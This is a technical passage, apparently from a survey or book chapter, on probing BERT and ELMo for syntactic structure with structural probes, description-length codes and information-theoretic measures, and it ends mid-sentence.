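UUAS rises significantly in all six languages, so White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They add that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention, the mechanism by which each word draws information from the others. The two formulas are proportional if the transformed vectors all have length 1 and attention uses the same matrix for both words.

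That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The RBF distance depends on the vectors only through $\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$, the linear probe's squared distance, and always rises with it. For the same *B*, both probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and DSpr depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would match it on both. The RBF probe scored higher because the linear probe's training did not find an equally good matrix.

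The kernel in effect changes the loss. With σ = 1, raising the linear squared distance from 1 to 2 adds 0.48 to the RBF value, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.005. The RBF value also never exceeds 2, so the probe cannot match tree distances above 2 and gains little from adjusting the distance between words that are already far apart. White and colleagues also notice this and suggest that it explains why UUAS improves more consistently than DSpr. Training concentrates on separating pairs of words that are adjacent in the tree from all other pairs, much as it does with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser, and the effect on UUAS is similar.

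The other two kernels can change the order of the distances, so they are better tests of non-linear encoding. The polynomial kernel raised UUAS in English and Tamil and lowered it in the other four languages. The sigmoid kernel lowered it in all six. These results give little reason to think that recovering BERT's trees requires a non-linear map, although a different kernel might still reveal non-linear encoding.

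White and colleagues did not measure selectivity or test an untrained network. They left out selectivity because its control tasks assign labels to word types, while tree reconstruction concerns whole sentences. Their gains, like the parser's, could come from syntax that a probe trained with the standard loss misses, or from better use of simple cues.

The Polar Probe of Diego-Simon and colleagues (2024), which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies alongside the ordinary structural probe, predicts the direction and grammatical relation of each edge as well as the distances. Its success would support a stronger claim about the vectors, since they would have to encode all three in a form that one simple probe can read. But the probe also receives more information from the treebank during training, so it has more opportunity to learn the grammar rather than read it from the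 vectors.

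## Measuring description length

A researcher who limits a probe's rank still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this decision by measuring accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits. They imagine sending a corpus's labels to someone who already has the word vectors, and calculate how long the message must be. This description length includes the bits needed to encode the labels given the probe's predictions and, directly or indirectly, the bits needed to encode the probe.

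### Sending labels in few bits

Suppose that Alice has the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If they share a probe that gives each correct label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, Alice can send all the labels in

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, 3 bits at one eighth, and almost nothing near certainty. The sum is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, so a lower loss means a shorter message.

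Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which treats all *K* possible labels as equally likely and takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. For 45 part-of-speech tags, that is about 5.5 bits per word. Compared with a code based only on label frequencies, a probe can shorten the message on average by at most the mutual information between labels and vectors.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, because Alice trained it on the labels he is waiting for. She has to convey the probe too, and Voita and Titov consider two ways to do this.

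### Paying for the weights

The simplest approach is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over weights and a rounding precision ε. Sending *m* weights θ then takes $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits. Halving ε adds one bit per weight, which is wasteful when many weights hardly affect the predictions.

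The variational code reduces this waste by replacing the exact weights with a distribution β over weights that work about equally well. Alice draws θ from β, but instead of rolling dice she lets the bits of some unrelated message determine the draw. This uses up $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits of that message. Once Bob has decoded the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find β, and work out which bits produced the draw. Those bits reach him for free, so Alice can subtract them from her costs. The precision cancels out, and averaging over β gives

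$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\,[L(\theta)]$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the cost of sending the labels with a probe whose weights are θ. The first term is the cost of the weights and measures how far β has moved from the prior. The second is the average cost of the labels. Training the probe means choosing β to minimise the total.

Suppose a weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the labels require the weight to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits to describe. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight that makes no difference to the labels takes no bits, because β can equal the prior. Effort is therefore high when many weights must take precise values, and a probe with a million weights can still have a short description if it uses few of them.

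Voita and Titov use a prior that favours sparse networks, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

### Paying for slow learning

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure. She sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

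$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} C_s$$

where $C_s$ is the cost of the labels in block *s* under the probe trained on the first $t_{s-1}$ labels. Alice encodes every block with a probe that has not yet seen it. If a few examples reveal the rule, later blocks are cheap. If the probe must meet each word before it can label it, she keeps paying for new words.

Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total covered. For tags, the first block holds about 950 words and takes around 5 kilobits to encode. The last block is half the corpus, so half of all the labels are encoded using a probe trained on the other half.

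This code doesn't give the model's description length separately, but Voita and Titov estimate it by subtracting the loss of the probe trained on all the data from the total code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that needs few examples. Treating the difference as the model's description length was only a heuristic until recently, because Alice sends labels but not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The proof doesn't cover a 64-row structural probe, which does not come close to fitting a treebank perfectly.

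The estimated description length of the model also depends on which loss one subtracts from the online code length. Suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels decided by coin tosses, which takes about 1,000 bits with the online code. If the final probe has memorised the labels, its training loss is zero, and subtracting it attributes all of those bits to the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the loss on new data, which is still one bit per label, so the difference is near zero. Their measure counts only what helps with new examples. Labels assigned at random to word types would still give a large difference, because the probe can use them on new sentences.

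### Tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tagging control task, in which every word type has a random tag. They used the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which had shown low selectivity. Accuracies are percentages on the test set, and code lengths are in kilobits for the 950,028 training tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control | Variational code: real / control | Online code: real / control |
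|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by 5.6 points, but the control task needs more than five times as many bits. Per word, the variational code takes 0.09 bits for the real tags and 0.49 for the random ones. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, yet its control code is still longer. (Voita and Titov call it twice as long, though the ratios are 1.6 and 1.7.)

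The pruned networks show the same contrast. The probe began with about 2.07 million weights, excluding biases. The layer 1 sizes that Voita and Titov report imply that about 40,000 weights remained after training on the real tags and about 307,000 after training on the random ones.

Some of this gap comes from the control task itself. Independent random tags can't be compressed, so any code must use enough bits to specify them all. If each tag takes about four bits (it would take 5.5 if all 45 tags were equally likely), a vocabulary of 50,000 types takes about 200 kilobits, whatever the vectors contain. The control code for layer 0 is not much longer than that. The codes for layers 1 and 2 are much longer, probably because words are harder to recognise from vectors that also encode their context.

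The 85-kilobit code for the real tags is too short to contain an arbitrary tag for each of 50,000 word types, so the probe cannot have memorised one for every type. But at four bits per tag, the code has room for about 21,000 types, and the 21,000 most common would cover most of a newspaper corpus. Much of the probe's accuracy could still come from memorised facts about common words.

Description length and selectivity also rank the layers differently for tags. Selectivity is higher on layer 2, at 7.9 points against 5.6, but both codes for the real tags are shorter on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity. The code lengths can't settle whether it does, because the control code is also shorter on layer 1, by 142 kilobits. This suggests that words are easier to recognise there, which would also help a probe that uses word identity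 to predict real tags.

### Stability across settings and seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the control task than on the real tags and two were less accurate, but the code for the control task was always longer. On layer 1, the variational code for the real tags ranged only from 82 to 85 kilobits, and the online code from 87 to 96.

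The control codes were much less stable. On layer 1 they ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits and from 477 to 790, and the smallest probes had the longest codes. The paper claims that description length doesn't depend on the probe's settings. That is therefore right for the real task and for the direction of the comparison, but the size of the gap does depend on the settings. Selectivity varied more, from 5.0 to 15.6 points.

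The random seed affected code lengths less than it affected accuracy. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), but with another it was more accurate on layer 2 (97.48% to 97.38%). Across five seeds, the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart and in the same order.

The two codes also agree, which surprised Voita and Titov because Blier and Ollivier (2018) had found variational codes for image classifiers to be much longer than online ones. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still cites that earlier result when choosing between the codes. Voita and Titov speculate that the particular variational method explains the difference. It would be safer to compute both codes for a new kind of probe.

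All of these control-task results are for tags. Voita and Titov did not use Hewitt and Liang's control for dependency edges, and they did not measure the description length of edges or tree distances.

### Dependency labels and untrained networks

Voita and Titov did test one task closer to syntax trees. The probe receives two words that share a dependency edge and predicts the type of relation, such as subject, from 49 labels. They compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0, instead of using random labels. The code lengths are again in kilobits and cover 203,919 word pairs.

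| Vectors | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
| Layer 1, untrained | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
| Layer 1, trained | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |

Voita and Titov say that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This roughly holds for the compression ratio, which is the length of the uniform code divided by that of the probe's code. In the variational form, the ratio rises from 7.1 on layer 0 to 10.8 for the untrained network and 14.0 for the trained one. But measured in bits, the untrained network saves 55 kilobits over layer 0 and the trained one 78, so the untrained network gets about 70 per cent of the saving. Its share of the gain in accuracy is almost the same, at 9.4 of 13.1 points. On this task, description length separates the two networks more clearly than accuracy only when it is expressed as a ratio.

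The probe also doesn't have to find the edge, because the researcher supplies both of the words that the edge connects. Pimentel and colleagues considered this task too easy.

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to phrase labels, using CoVe, a set of contextual vectors from a translation model. Better models generally had shorter codes, but code lengths were indistinguishable among models whose own prediction losses ranged from 1.9 to 2.5. The paper also used a structural probe but reported no code length for it, explaining in a footnote that the method needs categorical labels and so can't be applied directly to tree distances. No description length for a structural probe appears to have been published since.

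### Why the L1 loss is not enough

The L1 loss doesn't yield a number of bits. A gap of 0.7 between a predicted and a correct distance doesn't give the length of a message, because the probe assigns no probability to the correct distance. One could add a probability model, for instance by letting the probability of each whole-number distance fall exponentially with its gap from the prediction. Alice could then send the distance for every pair of words.

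This would count the same tree many times over. A 24-word sentence has 276 pairs of words, but the 23 edges of its tree determine all of their distances. For example, the tree of a three-word sentence must be a chain, with two distances of 1 and one of 2. There are only three such trees, so a uniform code needs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If Alice instead sends each of the three distances as an independent choice between 1 and 2, she needs 3 bits, because she reserves codes for eight tables of distances, five of which match no tree.

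Sending each word's head avoids most of the waste. The parser in *Pareto Probing* already gives each head a probability, so its cross-entropy is a code length, although Pimentel and colleagues reported only accuracy. With no information about which head is correct, such a code takes $n \log_2 n$ bits for $n$ words, since each head can be any other word or the root. That is 110 bits for 24 words, or 105 if the code is restricted to rooted trees. But a structural probe's distances are symmetric and don't distinguish a head from its dependent, so encoding the undirected tree is more natural.

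### A probability for every tree

The following construction is an illustration, not a published probe, but its parts are standard. It gives each possible edge the weight $w_{ij} = \exp(-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2)$, so that close words have heavy edges. The probability of a tree *T* is the product of its edge weights, divided by the sum of these products over all trees:

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big)$$

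*Bayesian Spanning Tree* (Duan and Dunson, 2021) uses the same form to estimate which variables in a dataset depend on one another.

*Z* is hard to compute directly because it is a sum over all possible trees, and a 24-word sentence has about 2.3 × 10³⁰ of them. The matrix-tree theorem gives this sum as a determinant. It uses an *n*-by-*n* matrix with $-w_{ij}$ in each off-diagonal cell and, on the diagonal, the total weight of all edges at word *i*. *Z* is the determinant of the matrix left after removing any one row and the matching column. *Efficient Computation of Expectations under Spanning Tree Distributions* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) gives the version for directed trees with a root and notes that the calculation takes time proportional to *n*³.

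For three words *a*, *b* and *c*, let the true tree be *a*–*b*–*c*, and let the probe's squared distances be 1 for *a*–*b*, 1 for *b*–*c* and 2 for *a*–*c*.

| Tree | Total squared distance | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c (true) | 2 | 0.135 | 0.576 |
| a–b, a–c | 3 | 0.050 | 0.212 |
| b–c, a–c | 3 | 0.050 | 0.212 |

Deleting the row and column for *c* gives the same *Z* as adding the three weights:

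$$Z = \det\begin{pmatrix} 0.503 & -0.368 \\ -0.368 & 0.736 \end{pmatrix} = 0.235$$

The true tree takes $-\log_2 0.576 = 0.80$ bits to encode, compared with 1.58 under the uniform code. By Cayley's formula, a sentence of *n* words has $n^{n-2}$ possible unrooted trees, so the uniform code uses $(n-2)\log_2 n$ bits.

The tree code's length changes more smoothly with errors than UUAS does. In the first section's example, "the dog chased cats", lowering the predicted distance between "the" and "chased" from 1.3 to 1.1 cuts UUAS from 3/3 to 2/3 but raises the code length of the true tree only from 2.50 to 2.66 bits. The uniform code uses 4 bits.

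The same weights give a probability for each edge, which is the total probability of the trees that contain it. In the three-word example, each true edge has a probability of 0.788 and the false edge 0.424. For the grammatical relations that Vigneaux and colleagues found were poorly recovered, edge probabilities would show whether the probe narrowly misses them or gives them very low probability.

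### The scale of the distances

The squared distances of 1, 1 and 2 match the tree exactly, so the L1 loss is zero, but encoding the true tree still takes 0.80 bits. Multiplying *B* by √2 doubles the distances to 2, 2 and 4, which shortens the code to 0.35 bits but increases the L1 loss. A probe trained with the L1 loss is therefore at the wrong scale for the tree code. Correcting this would require fitting an extra scaling factor or training *B* to maximise the probability of the trees.

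Training on tree probabilities would make the probe similar to the parser of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, whose loss compares the gold tree only with the shortest one. The tree code, measured in natural units, is the gold tree's total distance plus $\ln Z$, which depends on every competing tree. Unlike the parser, the probe couldn't lower its loss just by shrinking distances, because as *B* approaches zero, all trees become equally likely and the tree code approaches the uniform code.

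### From tree probabilities to description length

The 0.80 bits cover only the tree. A description length must also include the probe, which either of Voita and Titov's codes could account for.

For the online code, Alice would send whole trees, sentence by sentence. The first 0.1 per cent of the Penn Treebank's training data is 40 sentences with about 920 edges, from which Bob would have to train a matrix with 63,520 free parameters on BERT-large at rank 64. If that matrix assigns high probability to wrong trees, the next block could take more bits than under the uniform code. A higher rank could then lengthen the message even when it doesn't lower the final UUAS, an effect that Hewitt and Manning's rank curve doesn't show.

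Rotating the output of *B* changes no distances, but the variational code still spends bits on choosing a rotation. It cannot recover those bits if β treats the weights as independent, as Voita and Titov's does, because such a β cannot spread over the rotations. At rank 64 this affects 2,016 of 65,536 entries. For a square matrix on BERT-large it affects half of the entries, and the code would overstate the probe's complexity.

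A code for trees would also give long sentences more weight than the L1 loss does. Under the uniform code, a 50-word sentence takes 271 bits and a 10-word sentence takes 27.

A very short code would not show that the vectors encode trees, because the probe could be parsing with a few general rules. Such rules add very little to the description length, whereas storing thousands of facts about words adds a lot. To measure what the rules achieve, one could give the tree code edge weights that depend only on the distance between two words in the sentence, then count how many fewer bits the probe needs than this baseline. An untrained network would provide a stricter baseline.

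### Dependence on the prior

Pimentel and colleagues object that a description length always depends on the choice of prior. They write that, for linear probes, one can "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others in ways that don't match any intuitive idea of complexity.

The choice of prior can greatly change the code length, as the single weight from earlier shows. If the weight must be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits to encode under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Narrowing the prior's standard deviation to 0.1 raises this to 72 bits, and moving its mean to 1 as well lowers it to zero. Alice and Bob could even agree on a prior concentrated on a matrix that already parses English, and the parser would then take no bits to send. Less extreme choices also matter. The probe for real tags on ELMo's layer 1 kept about 40,000 weights, so one more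 bit for each would add about 40 kilobits to its 85. Voita and Titov's ten settings don't answer this objection, because they varied the number and size of the layers and not the family of priors.

The scale of the vectors raises the same problem. If all the vectors are divided by ten, the weights must be ten times larger to give the same predictions, which changes their code length under a fixed normal prior. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* standardises the vectors before applying the matrix, and a variational comparison between layers or models would need a similar step.

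The online code partly avoids this objection because it has no explicit prior over weights. Pimentel and colleagues concede in a footnote that it can be used to compare any kinds of probe, since it depends on the probabilities they produce and not on their parameters. On ELMo's layer 1, the real tags take 96 kilobits with the online code and 85 with the variational code, so Voita and Titov's choice of prior is unlikely to have produced the large gap between the real tags and the control task.

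The online code still depends on what Alice and Bob share at the start. If their initial matrix already parses English, the first trees take few bits to encode and the parser again adds almost nothing to the total. The learning rate, stopping rule and block sizes also affect the total. Voita and Titov's standard probes use the loss on 40,117 labelled development words to decide when to stop, so Bob would need those labels in advance. Donoway and colleagues therefore include the training algorithm in their definition. They recommend using the same order of examples in every comparison, or averaging over several orders.

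A researcher comparing two layers of one model can keep all of these choices the same, including the initial matrix. This is harder for models with vectors of different lengths. The matrix has 768 columns for BERT-base and 4,096 for GPT-J-6B, so the two probes cannot start from the same weights, and part of any difference between their code lengths may come from their different starting weights.

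## Deciding what "encoded" means

Unlike mutual information, which depends only on how vectors and labels occur together, a description length also depends on the prior or training procedure that Alice and Bob share. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe should estimate mutual information. They prove that, by this measure, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as its input sentences, so we could learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe.

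### Why the vectors hold as much as the sentence

Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the vectors that a model computes from it, and *T* a linguistic property, such as a word's tag or the whole tree. The argument has four steps:

1. Probing means estimating the mutual information $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, which is how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the property.
2. The model computes *R* from *S* alone. Processing one variable cannot add information about another (the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
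3. If no two sentences have the same vectors, some function turns the vectors back into the sentence. The same inequality then gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.
4. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The definition also settles which probe to use. A probe with predictions *q* gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is its cross-entropy, the average loss on new data. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that shows what the vectors encode.

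### Which premise carries the argument

The data-processing inequality is a theorem, so the argument can fail only in its definition of "encoded" or its assumption that every vector is unique. Pimentel and colleagues defend uniqueness by noting that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the vector space, so two vectors are infinitely unlikely to be identical if one ignores the limited precision of computer numbers.

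Newer work supports them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2, in which a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. They prove that two different texts almost surely have different vectors at their last token, both with random initial weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also found no identical vectors in billions of comparisons on six models. Identical vectors can still be forced, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are invertible only for inputs that occur in practice, not for arbitrary inputs, but this is enough for the argument.

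The proof does not cover BERT, whose vectors also depend on later words, although collisions seem no more likely there. In decoder-only models, the whole sequence of vectors is unique to a sentence, but each word's vector need not be. For example, the tree distance between "knows" and "man" is 1 in "She knows the man" but 2 in "She knows the man left", where "left" comes between them in the tree. Both words have the same vectors in both sentences, so every structural probe must predict the same distance for both. The vector of "left" identifies the full sentence, but the probe computes the distance between "knows" and "man" from their two vectors alone.

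Uniqueness is thus a safe assumption, so the argument depends mainly on the definition of probing, which has odd consequences. Because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also covers random weights, an untrained transformer has the same mutual information with the tree as a trained one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a starker example in *Conditional probing*. Numbering all sentences and representing each by its number also preserves all the information, but nobody would say that such a number encodes a tree in the sense that interests people who probe BERT.

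Under the three-part loss formula from Zhu and Rudzicz, given earlier, any difference in loss between two layers, or between a trained and an untrained network, must lie in the KL term if every contextual representation has the same $I(T;R)$. This term measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Pimentel and colleagues treat it as estimation error, but it contains all the differences that probing papers compare.

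They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but they knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously, except possibly one by Xu and colleagues (discussed below). They therefore leave open whether a representation makes trees easy to read, though they show that mutual information can't answer that question.

### Information gain in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. A control function **c** changes the vectors, whereas a control task changes the labels. Their control functions replace each contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word type, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in doing so, which equals the rise in uncertainty about the property:

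$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The data-processing inequality guarantees that it is never negative. With perfect probes, it equals the information the sentence adds once the word type is known, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

To estimate the gain, they trained separate probes on multilingual BERT and on the fixed vectors, and subtracted one loss from the other. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep neural networks with random settings as probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits for BERT and for fastText's context-free vectors, with the gain as a share of $H(T)$ in brackets. Dependency labels are the relations predicted in arc labelling, described earlier.

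| Language | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Gain | Labels: BERT | Labels: fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
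| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

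BERT beats fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages. It beats fastText on labels in every language, but by at most 12.2 per cent of $H(T)$, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT seems to encode little more syntax than a simple baseline. These percentages understate the gain, because the word types alone remove most of $H(T)$. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty about the label, and BERT removes 55 per cent of that. In Turkish, BERT removes only about 4 per cent of what fastText leaves.

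A true gain cannot be negative, so in Turkish tagging the BERT probe must fall short of its optimum by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

Their second baseline, which gives each word type an arbitrary vector and adjusts it during training, shows how large such errors can be. FastText also gives each word type a single vector, so the two baselines have the same mutual information with the labels as long as no two words share a vector. But in Finnish, the estimated uncertainty about dependency labels is 1.77 bits with the arbitrary vectors and 0.72 bits with fastText. These estimates should be equal, yet they differ by 1.05 bits, ten times BERT's measured gain over fastText. The difference probably arises because many Finnish word forms are missing from the training data,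 and fastText can build useful vectors for them from their spelling. The experiments therefore measure how easily a probe learns from the vectors, although their stated purpose was to estimate mutual information.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz claim that control functions are nearly equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Subtracting losses in either method gives an estimate whose error is the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. If the randomisation is perfect and the probes fit the real task equally well, the two methods' errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

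Perfect randomisation requires control labels that are independent of the vectors and altered vectors that are independent of the real labels. Control labels don't meet this condition because they depend on the word type. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues don't meet it either, because they deliberately keep the word type. In English, fastText vectors reduce the uncertainty about tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39, so they are far from independent of the tags. The proof therefore covers neither method as its inventors used it. In their experiments, Zhu and Rudzicz drew the altered vectors at random, and the two criteria still ranked probes quite differently.

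### Limiting what the extractor may do

Mutual information doesn't measure how easily information can be extracted, because its definition places no limit on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computation can break the code, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

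Their remedy is to fix the set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the reader may use, which for a probe is the probe family. Each function turns the vectors into a probability for every possible label. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected loss within the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this quantity when the reader receives the vectors:

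$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here ∅ means no vectors. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the result is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictions and a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the share of variance explained in a regression. The definition requires that the reader can always ignore the vectors and make the same prediction whatever they contain, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative.

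The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because decrypting a message can create it. A language model could likewise create usable information about trees from a string of words. Hewitt and colleagues use this argument against Pimentel and colleagues. Both groups accept the theorem that BERT adds no information, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the vectors encode a property, such as the structural probe's squared distance under a linear map.

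In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a parallel result for causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. Under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy once maps no longer have to be linear. Usable information doesn't provide one either, since its definition accepts any family that allows the reader to ignore the vectors.

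### Usable information about whole trees

One published estimate comes close to a structural probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model whose access to information it is meant to measure. They chose attention, the only part of a transformer that combines several words. Their probe scores word *j* against word *i* with

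$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$$

and turns the scores into probabilities for whole directed trees, normalised with the matrix-tree theorem. They also tried a restricted family with *K* = *Q*, which they call structural. It scores pairs by dot products, not distances, but like the structural probe it applies one matrix to both words.

A deep neural network estimated the mutual information between English sentences and their trees at 31.2 bits. Attention probes extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, while the best result from a structural probe was 23 bits. The 31.2-bit total applies to all three models because, on the earlier argument, mutual information is the same for every contextual representation. An untrained network should therefore contain 31.2 bits too, but the probe could not extract most of them. Trained and untrained networks can thus differ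 in usable information even when their mutual information is the same.

The gap of about five bits between the two families measures the information a probe loses when it has to use the same matrix for heads and dependents. It is not evidence that BERT's vectors lack part of the tree.

### Conditioning on a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different information about the label. Suppose that a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way, such as "love" as a verb in a text where it is mostly a noun. Most words follow their usual pattern, so a probe on this layer does worse than one on word identity. The difference is then negative, even though the layer encodes information that the baseline lacks.

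Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline *B* to both probes. One probe receives *B* joined to the layer's vector, and the other receives *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B)$. With unlimited probes, the gain of Pimentel and colleagues would equal this quantity, because the contextual vectors determine the word type. With limited probes the two can differ, since a linear map may fail to recover information from a layer that it could read directly from the baseline.

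The table gives results for linear probes on ELMo in bits, with the context-free layer 0 as the baseline.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Hewitt and Liang left open whether layer 1 predicts tags better than layer 2 only because words are easier to identify there. In these figures, layer 1's lead on fine tags shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01 once both probes are given word identity, so easier identification explains most of it. For dependency labels, the lead falls only from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

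Hewitt and colleagues did not test tree distances, but their method extends easily to them. A structural probe could receive each word's layer-0 vector, a code for its position, and its vector from the layer under study. Subtracting the score of the same probe with the layer's vector set to zero would show what the layer adds to the other two cues. This would test the third reading in the first section, that the probe builds trees from simpler cues, more directly than any random-label control.

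### Information after a limited number of examples

Usable information assumes that the reader has already found the best function in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead ask how much a learner can extract after seeing a dataset $d_N$ of *N* examples. The learner starts with a prior over a probe's parameters and updates it on the data. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in its expected loss when it receives the vectors:

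$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

The learner's beliefs determine its predictions, but the real distribution determines how often each outcome occurs. The result can therefore be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner believes that the second matches the first two times out of three. Without seeing the first coin, its expected loss is 1 bit. After seeing it, the loss is

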